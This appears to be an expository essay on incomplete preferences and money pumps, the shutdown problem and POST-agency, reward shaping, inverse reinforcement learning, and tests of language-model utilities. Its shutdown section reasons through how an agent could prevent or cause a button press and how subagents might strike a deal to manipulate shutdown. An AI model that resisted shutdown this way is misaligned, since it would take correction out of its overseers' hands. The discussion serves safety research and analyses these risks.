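His main example is a *single-sweetening money pump*. The agent has mushroom and knows that it can swap it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. An agent that vetoes any single swap that is a loss according to one of its utility functions will keep the mushroom, although it could have had pepperoni. In the *single-souring* version, the agent has pepperoni and can swap it for anchovy, and then anchovy for mushroom. An agent that chooses at random whenever it has no preference might accept both swaps and end up with mushroom when it could have kept pepperoni.

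Thornley proposes a different rule, the *Caprice Rule*. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. In the first example, it rejects keeping the mushroom, because pepperoni is better by both utility functions, and ends up with either anchovy or pepperoni. In the second, it also ends up with anchovy or pepperoni, never mushroom. The agent avoids both losses without acquiring a preference between anchovy and the other two.

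The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, if these are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. Suppose the agent has passed up X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the agent likes X better. If it also liked Y better than Z, the rule would force it to take something it likes less. But then it would like X better than both Y and Z, and would have taken X in the first place. The agent's past choices therefore only affect its choice between options it doesn't rank. McClennen's resolute candidate, by contrast, had to refuse contract C while still preferring it.

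The Caprice Rule is more attractive for one agent with two standards than for two people with vetoes. If the pair swaps mushroom for anchovy and then accepts pepperoni with probability *p*, John can expect 1 + 2*p*, which exceeds the 2 he gets from mushroom only if *p* is above one half. The rule allows the pair to stop at anchovy every time, so John would want a promise from David before agreeing to the first swap. A real committee may therefore need a contract where a single agent needs only a better rule.

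Thornley adds a dilemma for anyone who expects agents to complete their preferences. If the agent can see which trades are coming, it can follow the Caprice Rule and has no loss to avoid. If it can't see them, it may miss the pepperoni, but it won't know, so it has no reason to change. This leaves the case that Wentworth and Lorell describe, where a designer or a training process with foresight shapes an agent that has none. Thornley accepts that such a designer might complete the agent's preferences, but a designer who wants them incomplete can leave them that way.

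A designer may be unable to prevent losses by filling a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to choose between A and B. In half of the situations it may meet, choosing B would later let it get an improved A, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other half, choosing A would later let it get an improved B, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, it makes a mistake with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever *p* is. The designer can do better only if one situation is more common. If the first occurs 60% of the time, an agent that always chooses B makes a mistake 40% of the time.

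### Offers that may not come

Wentworth answers that foresight isn't enough, because the agent also has to know which trades it will be offered. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Wentworth thinks the small decision trees in Thornley's examples are a poor model of realistic environments, and that the examples would matter less in a world with many more chances to trade.

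Thornley replies that an agent can allow for uncertain offers by predicting what it would do if it received them. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of a pepperoni offer after the swap to anchovy, and the agent would accept it with probability *p*. Taking the anchovy then amounts to a lottery with a 0.5*p* chance of pepperoni and a 1 − 0.5*p* chance of anchovy. The agent compares this lottery with mushroom and chooses whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake.

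In the pizza example, the choices the Caprice Rule permits depend on the probabilities. If the agent would certainly accept pepperoni if offered it, the lottery gives John 2 and David 2.5, compared with 2 and 1 for mushroom. The lottery is as good for John and better for David, so the rule requires the agent to take the anchovy. If the chance of the pepperoni offer is only 0.4, the lottery gives John 1.8 and David 2.6. Mushroom is then better for John and the lottery is better for David, so the rule allows either choice.

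One reader objected that keeping the mushroom is a mistake whatever the chance of a pepperoni offer. If the offer comes, the reader argued, an agent that took the anchovy can get something better than mushroom. If it doesn't come, the agent has anchovy, and it doesn't prefer mushroom to anchovy.

Thornley accepts a weaker principle, that one gamble beats another if its result is at least as good in every case and better in some case. The reader's principle also allows cases where the agent has no preference between the results, and this leads to a cycle. Suppose the agent has no preference between A and B, and a small bonus or fee doesn't create one. A plus sign stands for the bonus and a minus sign for the fee, and a coin toss decides the two gambles.

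| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | B |
| First gamble | B− | A+ |
| A | A | A |
| Second gamble | A− | B+ |

B beats the first gamble under the reader's principle, because B is better on heads and the agent has no preference on tails. The first gamble beats A in the same way, A beats the second gamble, and the second gamble beats B. An agent that followed this principle would have cyclic preferences, which the dean exploits. Thornley is therefore right to reject it, and an agent with gaps in its preferences can keep its mushroom when pepperoni is unlikely enough without making a mistake by its own standards.

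### Petersen's theorems

Thornley sketched his rule in a comment, and Petersen (2023) formalized a similar one in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never even permits itself a sure loss or a missed sure gain. An agent that is both is *invulnerable*. Under his rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable at the time of choosing, roughly those to which it prefers no other available plan. It then picks any of these that no other acceptable plan strictly beat at an earlier stage.

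The rule works with weaker assumptions than transitivity. Petersen requires only that a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, never leads back to its start if it includes a strict preference. Even a myopic agent with such preferences is unexploitable when nothing depends on chance, because its strict preferences can't form a cycle. But it may still accept a loss when it has no preference either way, as in the single-souring pump.

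To rule this out, the agent has to plan ahead. Petersen proves results for two ways of doing so:

- A *naive* planner picks its favourite plan from where it stands, without asking whether it will later stick to it. With Dynamic Strong Maximality it is invulnerable under certainty. It is also invulnerable under uncertainty, provided that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
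- A *sophisticated* planner uses backward induction, and considers each possibility separately when it reaches a tie or a gap. It is invulnerable under uncertainty even without that condition.

A simpler rule that compared only the options at each point would not be enough for the sophisticated planner, because the planner could forget what it had passed up earlier. A resolute agent is the easiest case, since it carries out a plan that was acceptable at the start.

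The proofs assume that the agent faces a finite decision tree, has precise probabilities and keeps the same preferences throughout. Under those assumptions, they refute the claim that incomplete preferences must lead an agent to choose something worse by its own standards. They don't contradict the arithmetic of Wentworth and Lorell's contract, because the diners in the contract follow a different rule.

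Petersen also considers whether an agent that follows his rule gradually comes to act as if its preferences were complete, which he calls *trammelling*. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree, or has probabilities for the parts it is unsure of. The agent may pick pepperoni and act consistently from then on, but anchovy was equally acceptable at the start, and the agent has only carried out an arbitrary choice.

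Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the first moment and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences, so the trammelling still happens, but all at once. The result about weighted sums partly supports him. If the agent can randomise and rejects every plan that scores lower than another on all its utility functions, the plan it carries out also maximises some single weighted sum. But Petersen is right that this doesn't give the agent a lasting utility function, because it can choose as if it had different weights when it faces a new problem.

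Trammelling can occur if the agent discovers choices it had never considered. Petersen shows that it doesn't occur if the new choices lead only to outcomes that were already available. If they lead to new outcomes, he shows that trammelling is limited when the outcomes can be divided into classes such that the agent can compare any two in the same class but none in different classes. The agent then still chooses arbitrarily among outcomes that include at least one from each class.

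The limit applies if an agent can compare any two runs of the same length but never two of different lengths. Thornley's shutdown proposal is meant to give agents preferences of this kind. The limit doesn't apply to the full pizza menu. The agent can compare mushroom with cheese and cheese with anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy, so the pizzas can't be sorted into classes where it can compare any two pizzas in the same class and never two from different classes. The results about new choices also don't cover chance events, which Petersen left for later work.

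### Why the dispute matters for shutdown

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley asks how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes Thornley's main theorem, which concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Under six assumptions, including transitive preferences and backward induction, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome of shutting down.

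Suppose staying on is worth 10 to an agent and shutting down is worth 4. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, someone will press it with probability 0.5, so the agent's expected value is 7. If it can lower that probability to 0.1, its expected value rises to 9.4, so it interferes. It would have no reason to interfere if the two outcomes were worth the same, but designers can't rely on that. An agent that is indifferent between shutting down with 4 coins and staying on with 10 will prefer staying on with 11, and will then try to prevent the shutdown. If the agent has a preferential gap between two outcomes, a small bonus to one doesn't make the agent prefer it. Thornley therefore wants the agent to have preferential gaps between runs of different lengths.

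Wentworth and Lorell thought their argument counted against this plan. If agents have an incentive to complete their preferences, they will lose the gaps that keep them from interfering with the button. They concluded that either incomplete preferences can't be used for this purpose or someone has to find a way round their argument. The Caprice Rule and Petersen's theorems offer a way round the claim that gaps must lead to losses, but an agent that avoids losses may still interfere with the button.

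Wentworth's remaining worry, in his exchange with Petersen, is that a subagent that cares only about long runs and one that cares only about short runs could make a deal. Suppose an agent has one of two jobs, with equal probability, and people will shut it down early half the time if it leaves the button alone. The first job yields 10 coins in a long run and 1 in a short one, while the second yields 2 in a long run and 5 in a short one. If the agent leaves the button alone, it averages 6 coins in long runs and 3 in short ones. If it instead prevents shutdown on the first job and causes it on the second, it still has long runs half the time, but it now collects 10 coins in each long run and 5 in each short one. Both subagents would agree to this, just as John and David agreed to keep anchovy equally common, so the agent would interfere with the button every time.

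In Wentworth's view, the agent must never spend resources to change whether someone presses the button, even though it spends resources to get better outcomes in each case. Petersen replies that his theorems cover only one part of the proposal, and that Thornley adds further conditions on how the agent chooses under uncertainty, which are supposed to prevent such deals. But when Petersen wrote, he had not yet shown how an agent that satisfied both his rule and all of Thornley's conditions would behave.

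Another problem is that the agent may not care whether it keeps the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist losing that preference, because it would then sometimes choose Y. If it has no preference between X and Y, acquiring one will not lead it to do anything it now likes less. Thornley conceded in his reply that this seemed a serious limitation. He suggested training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences, but he would not want to rely on that.

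### POST-agency and its cost

Thornley developed the proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), and with Alexander Roman and others in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a complete run of the agent. Such an agent may prefer a long run with ten coins to an equally long run with nine, but has no preference between either of them and a shorter one.

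As Thorstad reports, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave like this in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that extends the game. They use two scores. *Neutrality* measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*), summed over all lengths *l*.

*Usefulness* measures how well it does for the length it has chosen:

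Usefulness = Σ P(*l*) · *C*(*l*)/*M*(*l*).

Here *P*(*l*) is the probability that the run has length *l*, *C*(*l*) is the average number of coins the agent collects in runs of that length, and *M*(*l*) is the highest average any policy could achieve. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

Neutrality can rule out deals only if it is measured separately for each situation. The agent in the last example has long and short runs equally often across its two jobs, which gives it the maximum score of 1. But it always brings about the same run length on any one job, so it scores 0 when each job is measured alone.

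Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less productive. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short run and 10 in a long one, and chooses between them. An agent that chooses each length half the time, and collects every coin it can, has a Usefulness of 1 and averages 5.5 coins. An agent that always chooses the long run also has a Usefulness of 1 but collects 10. If the long run offered 100 coins, the averages would be 50.5 and 100, and the loss keeps growing without limit as the long run offers more. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise this difference between Usefulness and usefulness in the ordinary sense.

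This loss isn't a money pump, because the neutral agent doesn't prefer a long run with 10 coins to a short run with 1. The loss falls on the people who wanted the coins. Designers have to decide whether the protection is worth that loss, which depends on how often their agent could usefully prolong its own work and how likely it would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

Thorstad doubts that the risk is as large as the argument for the proposal suggests, at least where carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. In Thornley's theorem nobody has asked the agent to shut down, and a request would give it information. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent if all goes well and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth 8.99. If an urgent request raises that estimate to 5%, carrying on is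 worth −40.5, and the agent should want to shut down although its utilities haven't changed. An agent that respects human wishes might also object to tampering with the button after such a request, whereas Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering as such.

The example works only if the agent gives catastrophe a large negative utility and believes the warning. Thornley argues that a separate safeguard is needed because designers will find it hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can sometimes fail to do what people want and still care enough about their wishes to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He thinks that those who expect shutdown to be difficult have to state and defend the stronger assumption that agents will care too little to heed it.

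*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines elements of both approaches. It models shutdown as a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, and the human signals both them and whether the robot should shut down. As in Thorstad's reply, the request matters because the robot acts on what the human wants. But the paper's title also lists incomplete preferences as a requirement for safety, and one of its conditions is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the robot's other actions must not depend on each other.

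## Inferring terminal utility from observed trades

An agent's behaviour is often the only evidence of whether it has the preferences someone wants it to have. Suppose David and another diner, Ruth, each trade pepperoni for mushroom with three rounds left. David likes mushroom less than pepperoni but hopes to trade it for sausage. Ruth prefers mushroom to pepperoni, with utilities of 2 for pepperoni, 3 for mushroom and 4 for sausage. As before, a vegetarian comes by with probability 0.3 in each round and offers sausage for mushroom. Both diners would accept, so someone who watched them until a vegetarian came would see no difference between them.

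### Telling the two diners apart

An observer can learn more by having a stallholder unexpectedly offer to swap pepperoni for each diner's mushroom at no charge. The table shows how much more mushroom is worth than pepperoni to each diner when the offer comes.

| Situation | David | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds left | 0.97 | 1.66 |
| Two rounds left | 0.53 | 1.51 |
| One round left | −0.10 | 1.30 |
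| No rounds left | −1 | 1 |
| Three rounds left, but the vegetarians have gone home | −1 | 1 |
| Three rounds left, but the chance of an offer has fallen to 0.1 | −0.19 | 1.27 |

With one round left, David takes the pepperoni and Ruth keeps her mushroom. The drawback of waiting this long is the 51% chance that a vegetarian has already come, in which case both diners have sausage and the observer learns nothing.

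Closing the onward market reveals terminal preferences at any time. If the vegetarians go home early, David will immediately want his pepperoni back, while Ruth will keep the mushroom, having lost only the chance of something even better. This works only if David knows they have gone. Otherwise he will keep the mushroom, just as Ruth does.

News about offers distinguishes David from Ruth only if it lowers the chance of an offer below about 0.126, where David stops preferring mushroom. At that threshold, holding mushroom gives him a one-third chance of getting sausage over three rounds, and he is indifferent between that gamble and pepperoni for certain. On a scale where mushroom is 0 and sausage is 1, pepperoni must therefore be one third, which matches his utilities of 1, 2 and 4. Ruth has no such threshold, because she prefers mushroom even if she can never trade it away.

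All three tests depend on what the observer knows about David's beliefs. Suppose he keeps the mushroom after the vegetarians leave because he has heard of a café that will swap it for sausage. An observer who doesn't know about the café will conclude that he likes mushroom.

### Rewards that cancel out

Some differences between agents never show in their choices. In *reward shaping*, a designer gives a learning program extra rewards along the way to help it find a good policy, but these rewards can instead lead it to a bad one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

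Their answer uses a *potential*, Φ, which is any function that gives a number to each state. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. On a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, the extra rewards, discounted to the start, add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

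The potential of each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so this term shifts every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

Suppose David has pepperoni, can swap it for mushroom, and is then certain to be able to swap the mushroom for sausage. He can stop and eat at any point, and he doesn't discount. Let the potential be 3 for mushroom and 0 for the other two states.

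| Step | David's reward | Extra reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap pepperoni for mushroom | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Swap mushroom for sausage | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Eat pepperoni | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Eat mushroom | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Eat sausage | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Starting from pepperoni, David gets 2 by eating it, 1 by swapping once and 4 by swapping twice. An agent with the new rewards gets 2, 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 − 3 + 4 = 4. Starting from mushroom, David gets 1 by eating it or 4 by swapping, and the other agent gets −2 or 1, so both swap. The two agents always make the same trades, even though David is rewarded only when he eats, and the other agent is also rewarded for getting a mushroom pizza and penalized equally for trading it away.

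The two also behave alike when the market is closed. If nobody will give sausage for mushroom, both eat the pepperoni. They also agree on which evenings are better and by how much, so an observer who can't tell them apart has lost little. Ruth is different because she would rather end the evening with mushroom than with pepperoni, so no potential turns David's rewards into hers.

The ambiguity matters more if the observer doesn't know how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the potential of each pizza is its value to David, which is 4 for all three. The new rewards are then 0 for each swap, −2 for eating pepperoni, −3 for eating mushroom and 0 for eating sausage. A myopic agent with these rewards would swap twice and eat the sausage, exactly as David does, because the rewards already include the results of his planning. If the vegetarians left, the myopic agent would still swap its pepperoni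 for mushroom, because its rewards were calculated for a market that included them.

An extra reward that isn't based on a potential can change the best policy. If the agent got 3 for acquiring mushroom but lost nothing by giving it up, and a stall would swap mushroom back for pepperoni, it could trade back and forth and collect 3 each time. The 1999 paper traces some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards of this general kind. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) treats a potential-based reward as a gradient, like the change in height along a path. Without discounting, these rewards add up to zero over any loop, so the agent gains no extra reward by repeating it.

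*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other extra reward may lead to a worse policy in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof needs strong assumptions about which moves between states are possible, and that later work allowed the potential to change with time. A potential for mushroom could therefore fall along with its value as the rounds run out.

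### Several environments or discount factors

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. The same difficulty arises with David and Ruth.

They assume an agent that chooses partly at random but takes better actions more often. The observer can then infer how strong a preference is from how often the agent chooses each action. If one of two actions is better by 1, for example, such an agent might choose it 73% of the time. An agent that always takes the best action would choose it every time, whether it was better by 1 or by 100.

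Even so, the observer can't recover the rewards from one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that for any such policy and any set of values, exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal and the values correct. Suppose there are three pizzas and two possible actions with each, so there are six rewards to find. The observer sees how often the agent takes each action, but the two frequencies for each pizza add up to 1, so they provide only three independent numbers. The remaining three numbers, one for each pizza, could be anything.

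An observer can fill this gap by assuming that the agent is myopic. Cao and colleagues note that many methods make this assumption implicitly. An observer who applied such a method to David with three rounds left would conclude that he prefers mushroom to pepperoni.

A better way is to observe the agent's trades under two discount factors. In the earlier example, David and the agent that delights in mushroom acted alike because a later loss of 3 cancelled that agent's extra 3. Now suppose that each step of delay halves a reward. David gets 2 from eating his pepperoni at once, but only 4 × 0.25 = 1 from making both swaps, so he eats at once. For the other agent, the two swaps are worth 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so it trades. An observer could produce the same effect by adding a 50% risk, after each step, that the restaurant closes and nobody gets anything more.

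Changing the environment can also help, depending on what the reward is attached to. Suppose the agent gets its extra 3 for accepting the stallholder's swap, whatever he hands over. If he starts handing over cheese, David refuses and the other agent accepts. But if the agent gets the 3 only for mushroom, it gets no extra reward for cheese, and the two agents still act alike. Cao and colleagues attach rewards to a state and an action, as in the first case, and show that two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, are enough to recover the rewards up to a constant.

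Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether the observations are enough to identify the rewards. With three pizzas, each environment leaves three values unknown, so two environments leave six. Because the same rewards must explain both environments, there are equations linking the six values. The observer can recover the rewards up to a constant exactly when these equations leave only one number free. Opening a drinks stall next door would not help, because it changes none of the trades in pizza. They also give conditions under which an observer can predict the best policy for a new environment without identifying the rewards, and that prediction may be all the observer needs.

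*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows which changes to the rewards preserve the optimal policies in a given task, and why combining several tasks reduces ambiguity about the rewards.

An observer who can choose the environments may need only a few. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates superficial ambiguity, which comes from how the rewards are written down, from ambiguity that more experiments can remove. Its algorithm finds the rewards on *d* states to within ε after watching the agent in a number of environments proportional to log(*d*/ε). David's case suggests why this number grows so slowly. If the observer sets the chance of sausage halfway between the highest at which David has refused mushroom and the lowest at which he has accepted it, each choice halves the remaining range,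 so seven choices locate his point of indifference to within 1%.

These results assume that the agent plans well for the environment it is in and that the observer knows how that environment works, so they don't cover an agent that is still acting on values from an earlier environment.

### Stored values that outlast their reason

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who pockets his car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, he takes the keys out again. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details underneath.

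Recomputing an expected utility takes effort, so it can be sensible to rely on a stored value for a while. In an online discussion of utility functions, one contributor wrote that they don't value money terminally but pretend that they do, because considering everything they might buy would take too much computation. Another replied that the approximation is fine, but that mistaking it for the thing it approximates is an error. The pretence works while shops and prices stay much the same, but fails on the last day of a holiday abroad, when a traveller's remaining coins are about to become useless to her.

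John Stuart Mill thought the change could go further. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that people first want money only for what it will buy, but come to want it for itself. The desire to have money is then often stronger than the desire to spend it, and may keep growing as the desires that money once served fade. In Mill's view, money has by then become part of what these people count as happiness, rather than a means they have forgotten to reassess.

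Suppose the vegetarians moved away a year ago and David still takes mushroom over pepperoni. He may not have heard that they left, he may still be using his old value of 2.971, or he may have come to like mushroom. Telling him that they left rules out the first explanation. If he is using an old value, asking him what he expects to do with the pizza may make him recalculate, and he will probably call his earlier choice a mistake. If he now likes mushroom, he can answer that he expects to eat it.

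Experience should also correct a stale value. Suppose that each time David ends up eating mushroom, he moves its stored value a tenth of the way towards the 1 he actually got. After seven such dinners the value is 1.94, and he goes back to pepperoni. If he is still choosing mushroom after 50 dinners, he probably likes it, unless he has stopped learning from experience.

A third kind of evidence is whether an agent still wants a thing after it loses the features that made it useful. If a central bank withdraws a banknote and no shop or bank will accept it, someone who knows this and wants money only for what it buys will throw the note away, while a collector will keep it. Mill's money-lover is harder to test, because he may want wealth for its own sake and still have no interest in paper that no longer counts as wealth. To test him, we would have to leave the money valid and take away everything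 he might spend it on, including gifts and security in old age.

Offering the agent a correction may also help. An agent who thinks one of her values is out of date has a reason to want it corrected, but an agent who has come to value a thing for its own sake has no such reason, because losing that value would make her less likely to get what she now wants.

An observer who can read the stored values can use the Bellman check to tell the two cases apart. If David's value is stale, his entry for mushroom with no rounds left is still 1, and his entries for earlier rounds are higher than that entry implies. If he has come to like mushroom, the entry for no rounds left has itself gone up. Nobody has such a table for people, and if no news, reflection or experience ever changes what David does, calling his value stale no longer helps to predict his choices.

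### A test on language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested large language models, AI systems that generate text, for instrumental values. They didn't watch the models trade. They described two states of the world at a time and asked a model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because models sometimes favour a letter. They then gave each state *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible under the formula

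P(model prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, not a potential. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better state 84% of the time.

To test for instrumental values, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. Suppose a model gives promotion a utility of 1 and burnout −1. If it values hard work only for its results, working hard should have a utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working hard 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Mazeika and colleagues fitted rewards to the final states to best explain all four of a model's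 utilities, and called the remaining error its *instrumentality loss*.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tended to have a lower loss (correlation −0.56). MMLU scores account for about 31% of the variation in loss. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the correlation was 0.13 and the loss stayed high. They conclude that models value some states as means to an end.

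The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Each scenario has four utilities and the researchers can choose two rewards freely, so only two numbers per scenario can count against the hypothesis. A model that rated all four states equally would fit perfectly, as the trivial value function did earlier, so a low loss supports the hypothesis only if the utilities differ. A model might also rate hard work at 0.4 because the people who wrote its training text admire it, in which case the model resembles Ruth more than David.

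The unrealistic probabilities help to rule this out only if the models had access to them. If a model still assumes that hard work usually leads to promotion, its utilities should fit the new probabilities badly, whatever produced those utilities. If the prompt stated the new probabilities and the utilities didn't change, that would suggest the model was using stored values it had failed to recalculate. A more direct test would be to tell the model that hard work now brings only a 20% chance of promotion. If it values hard work purely as a means, its utility for working hard should fall from 0.4 to −0.6. If the utility falls only part of the way, the model either values hard work for itself or hasn't fully accounted for the new probability.

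Other criticisms concern how the researchers obtained the utilities. The models had to choose "A" or "B", with no option for having no preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that models often pick the same letter when the options are swapped, and they count this as indifference. Averaging over the two orders improved their predictions of other choices, but a preferential gap would also lead a model to pick the same letter both times. To tell the two apart, they would have to improve one option slightly and check whether the model then chose it consistently. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), forced choices between two options are also known to be sensitive to framing and to generalise poorly.

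In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when the questions were translated, reworded or placed after long passages of code. Changing the model's job may matter more, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context affects how it ranks countries. One of the *Utility Engineering* researchers has also said that when models reason before answering, they trade off lives in different groups at much closer to equal rates. Their quick answers may therefore be closer to stored values than to calculated ones. All the models on the study's main list date from 2024 or earlier, so its results may not hold for current systems.

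Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such utilities affect what models do. They first confirmed that the stated preferences of seven newer models were consistent. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of the others. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would pay for something the model had ranked either high or low. A good essay was useful only for the prize it could win, so a model that valued essays instrumentally should have tried harder for the prize it preferred.

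Judges who didn't know which prize was at stake chose the entry written for the preferred prize 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could have done better, since judges chose the entry written after the model was urged to make an effort 76.8% of the time, and this effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations.

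There are other possible explanations. In three of the four kinds of prize, both the high-ranked and the low-ranked outcome saved lives, so the difference may have been too small to affect the writing. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, although they wrote worse entries when the prize was harmful, which suggests they didn't ignore the prizes altogether. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent answers to questions about preferences aren't evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. Their experiment didn't repeat the test with Bob's promotion, but it shows that a model can rank outcomes consistently without trying harder to get the ones it ranks higher.
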